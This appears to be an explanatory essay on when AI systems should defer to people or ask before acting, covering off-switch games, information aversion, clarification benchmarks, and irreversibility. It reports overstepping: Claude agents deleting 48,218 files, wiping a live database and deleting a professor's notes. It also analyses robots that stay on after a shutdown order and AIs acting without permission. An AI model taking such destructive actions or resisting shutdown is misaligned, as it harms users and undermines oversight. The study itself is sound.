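Both of Rob's ranges are 100 wide, so the gain is *m*²/200. When the worst case shrinks to a quarter of its size, from −40 to −10, the gain shrinks to a sixteenth. If the worst case were −1, the gain would be 0.005.

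Rob calculates this gain from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose Alice once had a frightening experience at that hotel and would rate the booking at −500. Asking would then save her 500, but Rob still values the question at 0.5 because it assigns zero probability to anything below −10. An assistant that honestly misunderstands its designer can easily make the same mistake. The more firmly it believes that the designer wants the projects deleted, the less it expects to gain by checking, whether or not the belief is justified.

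Making a system less sure of itself strengthens its incentive to defer, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this tradeoff by considering a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer and can set how uncertain the robot is. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Beyond that point, its value falls more steeply if it has more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot can't tell which of them is worth proposing. The paper concludes that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

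Removing the uncertainty altogether isn't safe either. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human with limited rationality who sends messages to an AI about their preferences. They found that the AI refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

### Agents that would rather not know

Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a claim after learning *E* equals its old probability given *E*. Neth argues that real AI agents may not meet either condition and may then have reason to avoid learning what people want.

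The simplest hotel case doesn't need these assumptions. If Alice's answer is always right and takes effect automatically, she gets the better of the two options every time, and almost any sensible method of choosing would favour asking. The assumptions matter when the system receives imperfect evidence and has to decide for itself how to act on it. Most complaints leave an assistant in that position. An assistant that hears "Not like that" learns something about the designer's wishes but still has to choose the next step.

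Expected utility treats a 10% risk of disaster as exactly a tenth as important as a certain disaster. Some theories allow an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. Such an agent may refuse free evidence because it gives extra weight to the risk of being misled.

For example, in a version of the hotel case, Alice would like the hotel in 90 cases out of 100, each worth 40, and hate it in the other 10, each worth −60. Rob could first read her old travel messages, which would seem to count against the hotel in 5 of the good cases and 2 of the bad ones. Rob is risk-averse. It values a choice by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

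- Booking at once scores −60 + 0.9² × 100 = 21.
- After discouraging messages, the chance that Alice would like the hotel is 5 in 7. Booking would then score about −9, so Rob would cancel.
- Reading the messages first therefore leads to −60 in 8 cases, 0 in 7 and 40 in 85. It scores −60 + 0.92² × 60 + 0.85² × 40, or about 19.7.

Rob prefers not to read the messages because it foresees that discouraging ones would make it cancel, and that in most of those cases Alice would have enjoyed the stay. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would book either way, so reading them would make no difference.

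Agents that represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities, rather than a single number, can also avoid information if they dislike ambiguity. Developers could decline to build such agents, but Neth replies that this has a drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants to be too.

The condition about Bayes' rule requires an agent to be *certain* that it will follow the rule, so an agent can follow the rule perfectly all its life and still fail the condition. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline to bet. Seeing the first flip should make no difference, but Ann thinks there is a probability *ε* that after seeing heads she will feel that tails is due and bet on it.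 By her present estimate, that bet loses 50 cents on average, so she expects to lose *ε*/2 dollars by looking at the first flip and does better not to look.

In Neth's other example the first flip is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads should raise Ann's probability of heads on the second flip to 2/3. A small bet on heads would then be worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. But Ann suspects that she might overreact, become almost certain of heads and take a much riskier bet, which by her present estimate would lose $2 on average. The value of looking is

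(1 − *ε*)/3 − 2*ε*

This is negative if *ε* is greater than 1/7. Similarly, if the designer's assistant knows that a single complaint about one archived file might convince it never to archive anything again, it may expect to serve the designer better by not inviting the complaint.

Neth gives two reasons why an AI agent might have such doubts about itself. Updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction, which an advanced agent would presumably know. Neth points out that for any doubt, however small, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

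"Some situation" could still mean a very rare one. In the example with the biased coin, Ann looks away only if her chance of overreacting is more than one in seven. In general, the agent should refuse to learn when *ε*, its chance of misusing what it learns, exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain if all goes well and *L* is the loss if it misuses the information. A small doubt is therefore enough only when the agent expects to gain little compared with what it might lose. But a confident agent does expect to gain little from learning more. If Rob expected to gain 0.5 from hearing about Alice's tastes and to lose 50 by misapplying what it heard, a doubt of 1% would be enough.

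### When asking has a price

Asking a question takes up a person's time and leaves the system idle until they answer. If asking Alice reduces utility by 1 unit, Rob should still ask in the first hotel example, where deferring now yields 17, compared with 10 for booking without asking. In the second, deferring yields 39.5 and booking yields 40, so Rob should book without asking. With a range 100 units wide, the gain from asking is too small to make up for the lost unit once the worst case is better than about −14. Rob would then book despite believing there was up to about a 14% chance that Alice would be better off without the booking.

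The same penalty for asking could lead the assistant to delete the designer's archive. At 90% confidence, the assistant gains 6 by asking and should ask. At 99%, the gain is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6, which is too little to justify asking, so it deletes the projects without checking. This policy saves the designer many pointless questions and is reasonable if the assistant's confidence is justified, but otherwise the assistant has destroyed the designer's work by following the calculation.

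Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, study what happens when the off-switch game lasts for many rounds. The game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. Under the best policy, the robot sometimes acts on an uncertain guess without giving the owner a chance to object.

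Asking people to approve a whole plan at once requires fewer questions. But people make more mistakes when judging long plans, which gives the robot less reason to accept their verdict. Breaking the plan into small steps makes each verdict more reliable, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of steps. Making people's decisions more rational, as the theorem requires, can therefore mean asking them more questions.

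Extra rounds also create a problem when the robot can ask questions without penalty. Suppose the game has 100 rounds, one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but it stays on and proposes something else because shutting down would give up the other 99 rounds, in which it might find the good action. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". A human who wants a better proposal can then ask for one, so the robot has no reason to treat "shut down" as a request to keep trying.

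Freedman and Gleave don't regard all of this as dangerous. A robot that skips some questions may still value feedback and stop when told to. In their examples, robots that aren't fully corrigible mostly pause, gather information or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. In a comment on the work, Gleave preferred an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, as long as it is calibrated, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure.

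### What an idealised model can establish

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game as a simplified model, not a realistic description of people and machines. They compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a very simple game that stands in for many complicated conflicts, and said it still produced "qualitative results that we expect to generalize". In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described assistance games, the broader class of such models, as "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. They can help identify promising directions and likely failures, but they don't show how to build a safe system.

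A model with unrealistic assumptions can still show which way an incentive points, even if it doesn't predict exactly what any system will do. In this model, a system that cares about a person's utility, and knows it may be wrong about it, has an incentive to let the person object because it gains from their knowledge. Occasional human mistakes or small departures from Bayes' rule weaken that incentive but in most cases don't remove it. The model also shows what the incentive depends on, which a developer can use to predict where it will fail.

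The reply doesn't show that AI agents will always defer. Neth describes a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that they will: the proof needs strong assumptions that many real agents may not satisfy, while weaker assumptions that cover more agents support a much weaker conclusion. Even rare failures could matter if they involved irreversible changes, and Neth sees no good reason to assume that failures would be rare. Current AI systems may not fit the mathematical model at all. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

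The direction of an incentive also doesn't settle what a system will do when the incentive is weak. Rob had a reason to ask Alice in both hotel examples, but in the second a cost of 1 outweighed it. The important question in such cases is whether the system's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that merely designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because methods of tracking uncertainty were not yet good enough for systems powerful enough to pose that risk. Hadfield-Menell concluded that researchers should invest heavily in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people want.

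## When a helpful system asks before it acts

A question can reveal a misunderstanding before it does any harm. If the assistant asks "Shall I delete the finished projects?", the designer can say no, and doesn't have to find an empty folder to learn of the mistake. The argument for self-correction has two weak points: the correction may come too late, and the person may never notice the mistake. Asking helps with both, but the assistant has to decide to do it.

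### What the decision depends on

Under Christiano's 2018 definition, an aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants when deciding whether to ask a question, just as it does when choosing between apples and oranges. It should weigh how important the choice is to the principal, how confident it is in its own guess, and how annoying the question would be.

Let *q* be the probability that the assistant has misread the request, *L* the loss if it acts on a misreading, and *c* the cost of interrupting. Asking is worthwhile when *qL* > *c*, or equivalently when

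*q* > *c*/*L*

With the earlier figures of 60 for a wrong deletion and 1 for a question, the threshold is about 1.7%, so an assistant that is 90% sure should ask. But if it wrongly believes that the designer keeps a backup, which would reduce the figure for a wrong deletion to 5, the threshold rises to 20% and it won't ask. It also won't ask if it thinks the designer hates interruptions and therefore sets *c* at 10, which raises the threshold to about 17%.

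Christiano pointed out that an aligned AI may misunderstand when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so avoid questions that it should have asked. This honest misunderstanding is unusually hard to catch because the designer never sees the questions that the assistant decided not to ask. A single question about when the designer wants to be interrupted could guide hundreds of later decisions, but to ask it, the assistant would first have to suspect that its view of interruptions might be wrong.

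### Why a perfectly helpful system sometimes acts unasked

In the original off-switch game, the person is rational and knows everything relevant to the decision, so a system that is unsure what they want always does at least as well by deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI and the person each see something the other doesn't.

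Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants to delete some files and runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has a program for deleting them, which works either only on version 1.0 (legacy code) or only on version 2.0 (modern code). The person knows the version but not the type of code, and the AI knows the type of code but not the version. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the program has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

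| Person's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete anything.

Suppose the AI always waits for permission. The person then has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person says no. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person says yes. The average payoff over the four cases is

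(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. The person still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The average payoff is

(3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4

Garber and colleagues found that no other pair of strategies does as well.

The whole improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0. An AI that always waits never runs it, because the person fears a crash and refuses a program that would have worked. The AI can see that its code is harmless, so it does better to run it without asking. Asking is still valuable with modern code, and an AI that never asked would earn only 1/2.

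An AI may therefore act without permission because it knows something that makes the person's answer a worse guide than its own judgment, and not because it is overconfident or indifferent to the person's wishes. The original game is a special case in which the AI knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is then among the best strategies, even if the person doesn't know everything.

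Waiting works badly in the File Deletion Game partly because the AI's request contains so little information. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person would allow legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuse the other two combinations. The average payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could safely wait every time. In general, an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can safely wait. But in some games, giving the AI just one extra message to choose from makes it defer less under the best strategies.

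The wording of a question matters for the same reason. If the assistant asks "May I go ahead with the clean-up?", the designer pictures an archive and says yes. Asking "May I permanently delete these 40 finished projects?" lets the designer see the misunderstanding and object.

It would be natural to expect an AI to ask more often when the person knows more. A variant of the game shows that this can be false. There are now three equally likely versions and two types of code:

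| Person's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the person sees only the first digit of the version number, so 1.0 and 1.1 look the same. The person refuses on both and agrees on 2.0. The AI does best by always waiting, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Then the person learns the full version number and can now refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1. Those are the right answers for code B but the wrong ones for code A, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1, and the person still can't see which code the AI has. So the AI asks only about code B and runs code A without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI kept asking about both. The AI now asks half as often, even though the person is better informed and the outcome is better.

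Garber and colleagues assume that the person is rational, that asking is free and that the game lasts one round. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything a person cares about, in which case an AI that avoids the off switch to maximise them may be cause for concern.

The model is also limited as a guide to honest misunderstandings because its AI knows the payoffs. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 actually erased the person's photographs, but the AI believed the code would fail harmlessly. The AI would make the same calculation and run the code without asking. The game shows that an AI with accurate beliefs sometimes has good reason not to ask, but the same reasoning can lead an AI to act on a mistaken belief.

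### Whether current models ask

Language models often answer an ambiguous question without mentioning the ambiguity, even when they can recognise it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA collection. People had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous, meaning that they had several reasonable readings, and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

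When Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models to answer the questions instead, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for answers that people rate as useful, so the models learn not to express uncertainty.

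The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". Trivia answers matter little, so a system that weighed the importance of the answer against the annoyance of being asked a question might reasonably guess. The models were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

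*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on more practical tasks. It contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. One version gives all the necessary information. The others leave out or blur the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent is allowed to do. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees.

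Nobody answered the agents' questions during these runs. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result when it had full information. The main figures, in percent of runs, are:

| Information given | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
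|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents often got stuck when the goal was missing, and many of them asked. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual but violated those constraints almost every time. None of these runs succeeded, so an answered question would have raised an agent's chance of success from zero to about 76%. The estimated gain was 3.2 points, which implies that agents asked in only about 4% of these runs.

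When the designer's assistant overwrites the file dates that the designer relies on, it is like an agent breaking a rule that nobody had told it, and it would be harsh to blame either. The result shows why questions are a poor safeguard against that kind of mistake. A missing goal makes it hard for an agent to proceed, but an agent can carry on without noticing a missing constraint. The agents did much better when a rule was merely vague, keeping to the constraints in 46.6% of runs. But they still seldom asked what the rule meant, and answers to their questions would have raised the share of fully successful runs by only about 3 points.

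How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer who tests a model in one harness may therefore learn little about how often it will ask in another.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found little sign that agents save their questions for the actions that matter most. If they did, asking rarely would be sensible. The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory instruction, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always holds back scores 0%.

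Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that did not. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini, 59.4%, but Gemini was better at acting (90.5%) than at holding back (65.4%), while Claude was slightly better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

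In about half of the pairs, the agent was asked to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. In the rest, it was asked only for a report or an analysis. A system that considers the stakes should generally be more cautious about making changes. When agents should have held back, they refused or asked in 63.0% of tasks that involved changes and 62.0% of tasks that didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. This is only a rough test of whether agents respond to the stakes, since an email may matter less than a badly wrong report, but it suggests that whether a task involved changes had little effect on how cautious these models were.

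Some agents asked too late. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent that had seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on.

The tests have weaknesses. An automated process generated the tasks, though three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and each judged at least 94% of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models have since appeared. But the results give no reason to assume that greater ability will fix the problem by itself. Across successive versions, Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

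### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks like these include traps, which may be rare in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

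The reasons for stopping show what the questions were about. Claude itself classified a sample of the stops:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

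An agent can learn what the user wants by offering choices, clarifying requests or seeking approval, which together account for 59% of the stops. When it stops to gather test results or ask for passwords, it mostly gets access or facts about the world. Counting all of an agent's questions therefore exaggerates how often it checks its understanding of the user.

People interrupted for somewhat different reasons, most often (32% of interruptions) to supply missing technical context or correct Claude. A question from Claude would probably have helped in some of these cases, but the category also includes ordinary technical mistakes.

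Users changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. When users supervise this way, more depends on Claude deciding to stop, because its actions don't need approval first.

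These figures show that a widely used agent does ask questions, and asks more when the work is harder. As Anthropic acknowledges, they don't show whether it asks at the right moments. Some questions may have been unnecessary, and a planning feature in the product may have prompted others. Asking matters most before irreversible actions, which appeared to make up only 0.8% of a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. An agent could therefore ask plenty of questions and still fail to ask most of the ones that would have prevented lasting harm.

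### What too many questions cost

If agents ask too little, developers could tell them to ask about everything. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4 in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. One set of instructions gave the model no guidance about ambiguity. Another told it that the requests would be ambiguous and that it should clarify every ambiguity before answering and make no assumptions. This policy is much more extreme than asking when in doubt.

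On AmbigQA, telling the model to clarify everything reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But it also lengthened the average conversation from 1.90 turns to 4.20 and lowered accuracy from 63.47% to 59.80%. The model asked an average of 1.83 questions per conversation that repeated something it had already asked or learned. Sometimes it kept asking for finer distinctions on a question the user had already answered. Each conversation had a limit of ten turns, so this repeated questioning may explain some of the lost accuracy.

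The effect of the order to clarify depended on the task. When the model wrote database queries, accuracy fell from 66.20% to 61.66%. When it drew charts from tables, accuracy was about the same (69.48% without guidance and 70.06% with the order), and conversations grew only from 1.83 turns to 2.30. Chart requests leave less to ask about because the table limits what they can mean.

The experiment also made guessing unusually safe. Dutta and colleagues used a simulated user who knew the intended reading and pointed out every wrong assumption. A model that guessed wrongly could try again, so a bad guess usually added one turn. The designer's assistant may not get a second attempt after it deletes the archive, and the designer may not notice the mistake. The results show that indiscriminate questions can make a conversation worse, but they understate the value of asking before an action that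 does damage.

Instructions to ask more selectively worked better. Dutta and colleagues examined 600 conversations to find recurring mistakes, then wrote rules to prevent them. They told the model to ask only about real ambiguities, put all its questions in one message and treat the user's answers as final. On AmbigQA, conversations averaged 2.10 turns, and wrong assumptions fell to 0.68. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions rose from 31.84% to 39.49%. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.68%. The researchers also told the model in advance that the requests were ambiguous, so it had less need to recognise this itself.

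Other researchers train models to make the decision. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone left models either asking about every request or asking questions too vague to recover the missing information. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a small model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more predictable. In simplified form, the reward is

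log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)

where *G* is the user's true goal, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. A question that teaches the model nothing about the goal earns nothing, and neither does staying silent.

Deng and colleagues tested the model as a helper to other AI agents on 165 simulated customer-service tasks. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agents succeeded 14.9% of the time, slightly below the 15.4% they managed with no helper. After training, it asked only 1.3 questions per task, yet success rose slightly, to 17.8%. Unlike the value of information, the training reward gives credit for any answer that makes the goal more predictable, even one that couldn't change what the agent does.

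A high rate of asking does not by itself show that training has worked. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95% of the time. Some other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed considerably in how often they chose correctly, because an agent can also ask when nothing is missing.

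These training methods depend on somebody knowing what the user meant. Deng and colleagues' reward requires the true goal, and Li and colleagues' requires the correct answer. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, start with a complete question, remove important details and keep a list of what they removed. During training, the model loses 2 points for answering too early, loses 0.8 for a question that addresses nothing on the list, and gains 1 for a question that covers the whole list. They report better accuracy and more efficient conversations, including on subjects outside the training.

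A model trained this way practices noticing when a detail is missing. But an assistant that takes "clear out" to mean "delete" may see nothing to ask about in "clear out the old project files", because the request includes an action, a folder and a description of the files.

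## Actions that cannot be undone

An assistant that sees no reason to ask a question will sometimes act on a misunderstanding. If the designer can reverse the action, complaining afterwards can still get the mistake fixed. An action is irreversible if the principal cannot undo its harm without unacceptable expense or effort, and complaining about it can only help the assistant do better next time.

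### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A developer who waits can still build, but once the area is built on, people can't get the wilderness back if they find they preferred it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because building gives up the chance to act on what people will learn. The value of keeping that chance is called option value. Irreversible development can still be justified under their argument if its expected benefits make up for the lost option as well as the other costs.

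The same reasoning applies to the designer's assistant. Suppose that deleting the finished projects gains 10 if the assistant has read the request correctly and loses 50 if it has not. Waiting for the designer's answer costs 1 and reveals the truth. At 90% confidence, the two choices are worth

act now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

wait: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

The option to ask is worth 5 here, because it gives a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a loss of 50. Asking loses 1, so the net gain is 4. The threshold is again the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake, here 1/50, so the assistant should act without asking only if it is more than 98% confident.

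A false belief in a backup again makes the assistant less careful. If it thinks the designer could restore the files with a loss of only 2, it values acting at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, compared with 8 for waiting. It therefore deletes the projects at 90% confidence, although acting is really worth only 4. It would also delete them at any other confidence above 50%.

A real backup may not help either, if the designer notices the loss only after the backup has expired. Let *u* be the chance that undoing the deletion fails for any reason. A wrong deletion then costs 2 + 48*u* on average, and at 90% confidence the assistant should wait if

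0.1 × (2 + 48*u*) > 1

which means if *u* is greater than one in six. An assistant that trusts the backup completely should therefore still ask if it doubts that the designer will look in time.

Timing also matters for Good's theorem, which applies only if the agent still has the same options after learning. An assistant that deletes something before hearing the objection gets the same information as one that asked first, but it can no longer choose to keep what it deleted.

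### Whether a system can tell what is irreversible

Shah expects that a well-motivated system would avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understand their values better. This applies the idea of option value to uncertainty about values. The less a system knows about what people want, the more it gains by keeping their options open.

Dai asked how a system could tell what was "high-impact" before it knew what people valued. Dai thought "reversible" had the same problem. Nobody can reverse all the consequences of an action, so calling one reversible means that people can undo its effects on the things that matter to them. In Dai's view, Shah's rule would work only for a system that was slightly unsure of people's values. Such a system could avoid anything that would be irreversible and high-impact under any of the likely sets of values. For a very unsure system, this might rule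 out almost every action.

Moving the finished projects from the designer's folder to the archive drive, for example, overwrites the file dates that the designer relies on. Moving the files back doesn't restore those dates. The move looks reversible because the assistant can return every file, and it would have to know that the dates mattered to see the problem in advance.

One reply to Dai drew on attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an AI's side effects. The method doesn't require the system to know what people value. The system takes a set of goals, which can be random, and measures how much an action *a* would change its ability to achieve them:

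penalty(*a*) = average over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the system could achieve goal *i* after taking the action, and *Q*ᵢ(∅) is how well it could achieve the goal after doing nothing. The reply cited unpublished experiments in which even random or simple goals produced the desired behaviour. Deleting the projects would affect many possible goals, from reprinting a poster to settling a bill, so the method would discourage it without needing information about which of these the designer cares about. It would do much less to protect the dates, because overwriting them adds nothing to the penalty if no goal in the set depends on them.

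In an example from Stuart Russell, an AI has a plan that would fix the climate but turn the sky orange. Russell argues that an AI that knows it is unsure of people's preferences has a reason to ask them about the sky first, while an AI that treats the climate as its whole objective does not.

Shah's expectation holds up well here, as long as the AI realises that people might care about the colour of the sky. It doesn't have to know how bad an orange sky would be. With billions of people affected, even a 1% chance that they would mind very much is enough reason to ask.

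But the plan would have thousands of other effects, on rainfall, plant growth and the look of photographs, and the AI has to decide which ones to mention. If it thinks only harvests and health matter, it will treat the colour of the sky as a detail. If it lists every effect that someone might conceivably dislike, the people approving the plan may never reach the line about the sky. The AI already needs some idea of what people value to choose what to ask about, which is a milder form of Dai's objection.

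Reversibility is no easier to judge. Suppose the sky's new colour comes from particles that fall out of the air within two years. The AI might call the change reversible, but if the particles also cool the planet, people can have their blue sky back only by giving up the cooling. Waiting also closes off some options, because ice sheets melt and species die out while people argue about the colour. A rule against irreversible, high-impact actions doesn't settle which of these losses to accept.

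Deleting the only copy of somebody's work is a much easier case. It is a permanent loss on almost any view of what the owner wants, so a system could recognise the harm while knowing very little about the owner. Shah's expectation is therefore most reasonable for familiar kinds of harm, and Dai's objection is strongest for new ones. In 2026, however, users reported that AI agents had caused familiar kinds of harm too.

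### Three reported losses

In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the project was software for analysing historical stock options data. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its fixes on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the test copy, known as the mirror.

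Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the developer's explanation of what went wrong. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the working files. The script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and erased the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

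On this account, the agent knew that the developer wanted the originals left alone but was wrong about which files were the originals. After the script finished, the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The deletion also damaged the local records of Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and neither report mentions any recovery. The only source is a Reddit post by the developer, which had already disappeared when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

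*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a similar report from July, describes a developer who was reworking a website's comparison pages with Claude Opus 5. The developer connected the agent to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command uses a scratch database, called a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the address of the live database. The command wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It then began rebuilding from an outdated plan that left out two of the tables.

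Antipov says that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command could also mean that the agent knew the database was live but didn't know the tool would empty it. In either case the agent was wrong about the facts, and nothing in the account suggests that it thought the developer wanted the users deleted.

Within minutes the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then wrote that the database was destroyed and accepted the blame. The developer recovered some of the data from backups and other copies, but the site still needed an unplanned rebuild. This account also comes only from the user, in a Reddit post.

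In the November case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn term and a set of class notes from 2023. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that Claude admitted this before Baude had noticed anything. Claude also asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, or wanted it to try. It had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox.

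It isn't clear what Claude believed when it deleted the files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes it as blaming "my own carelessness", which doesn't explain much. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that neither the model nor how it accessed the files is public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a fault in its tools or permissions that were too broad. A misread instruction seems the least likely, because no ordinary reading of "update the page numbers" includes deleting a syllabus. Baude published a screenshot of Claude's admission, but the description of the task is his own.

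In all three accounts, the agent reported the damage unprompted soon after causing it, as a sincere helper should, but the admission did not restore anything. Baude got his files back because Dropbox had kept them, but the September developer had no such copy. We can't tell from these cases how often agents confess, because an agent that never notices its mistake leaves no confession to post, and people are more likely to share a dramatic loss than a dull one.

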